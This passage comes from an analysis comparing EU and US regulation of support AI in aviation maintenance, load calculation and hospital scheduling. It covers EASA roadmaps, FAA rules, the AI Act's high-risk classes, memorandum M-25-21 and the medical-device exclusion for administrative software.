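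EASA currently has no AI rules specifically for maintenance organisations or makers of ground software. It evidently intends to cover maintenance, since its *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023) lists maintenance among the areas that AI affects, and both the corrosion and the thermography examples concern work on the ground. *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 1.0* (2020) went further, arguing that engine makers now sell flying hours instead of engines, so for them reliable departures and safety are part of the same concept. The second proposal will determine how far the rules extend to parts ordering or crew planning.

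Aviation law already applies to airlines and maintenance organisations, whether or not their software learns from data. A European airline needs approval for its maintenance programme and for changes to it, although regulators can let an organisation approve smaller changes itself. A planner therefore cannot lengthen a required inspection interval just because a model recommends it.

### American rules

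The FAA has no equivalent of the AI Act's high-risk class. Its AI roadmap is a plan that creates no duties for maintenance shops. The agency controls support AI through general rules on maintenance and operations. For example, when it authorises a maintenance credit, it considers how severe a failure would be. A mechanic using a manual-search tool must still follow the manufacturer's current manual or another method the FAA accepts, whatever the tool displays.

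Federal agencies have separate rules for their own use of AI. In April 2025, the White House budget office told them in memorandum M-25-21 to identify "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test these systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them, train their operators and provide human oversight. They had a year to comply.

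This definition depends on the effect of the output, so it could cover maintenance-planning software as easily as a medical tool. But coverage also depends on how an agency interprets "principal basis". The agency could argue that a mechanic's judgement is the principal basis for a repair and the model's forecast is only one input. The memorandum also excludes AI in national security systems, which would exempt much military logistics software, and it does not bind private airlines or hospitals.

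Medical device law takes the opposite approach. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress removed software for the "administrative support of a health care facility" from the definition of a device. The statute's examples include appointment schedules, admissions and inventory management. Such software does not diagnose or treat anyone, and the exclusion spares hospitals and developers a device review for what is mostly office work.

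Congress also removed some other software from device law, including certain tools that support doctors' decisions. The Food and Drug Administration, which regulates devices, can bring those tools back under the law if it finds that they are likely to cause serious harm. It has no such power over administrative software, so a scheduler that repeatedly delayed urgent appointments would remain outside device law even after the harm became known.

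### Three uses under these rules

| Use | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Model that delays an aircraft inspection | Approval of the change to the maintenance programme; AI rules still to come | FAA authorisation to change the programme |
| Load calculator | Airline must verify the software's output; AI rules still to come | Airline is responsible for each load manifest |
| Hospital scheduler | High-risk duties from December 2027 if it allocates work by staff behaviour or traits | No device review; possible high-impact duties in federal hospitals |

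The corrosion model would receive the most oversight, because an aviation authority has a say before the inspection date changes. Its status under the AI Act is less certain. A missed detection could bring down the aircraft, so the model meets the Act's test for the effect of failure, but it must also be a component of the aircraft. The Commission accepts that an add-on or a remote service can qualify as a component, but a planning program that runs on an airline's own server and never exchanges data with the aircraft is harder to classify as one.

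If the model only changed the order of jobs within their due dates, the airline would not need approval for a new interval. The authority might not learn that the model had affected safety unless jobs began to run late.

The American and European systems both make the airline responsible for a load calculator. American rules require the airline to prepare an accurate load manifest, the list of what is on board, before each take-off. Under EASA's guidance in Europe, airlines that use computerised load systems should verify the output at least every six months and check that the system processes changes to its input data properly. The six-month check would have come too late for TUI, which had wrong load sheets within two weeks of a software upgrade, so the check on input changes was the relevant one.

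An airline that used an AI model to estimate passengers' weights would have the same general duties. Neither set of rules specifies how many flights the airline should test, or whether it should check for estimates that are consistently too high or too low. EASA's second proposal could fill this gap if it covers flight operations on the ground as well as in the cockpit.

Whether the AI Act classes hospital scheduling software as high-risk depends on what the software does. If it assigns nurses' shifts based on their past behaviour, it will be high-risk. If it forecasts patient arrivals and sets the number of nurses, the worker-management entry probably does not apply, although a low forecast could leave patients without enough care. Software that double-books patients who seem likely to miss appointments is hard to classify, because it evaluates individuals but does not decide whether they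 are entitled to treatment.

In the United States, device law would exempt all three programs. A federal hospital, such as one run by the Department of Veterans Affairs, would still have to consider whether a program's output was a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect patients' health. A private hospital could buy the same software without making that assessment.

The EU AI Act classes AI for emergency patient triage as high-risk, but it has no separate entry for software that decides how many nurses are on duty.
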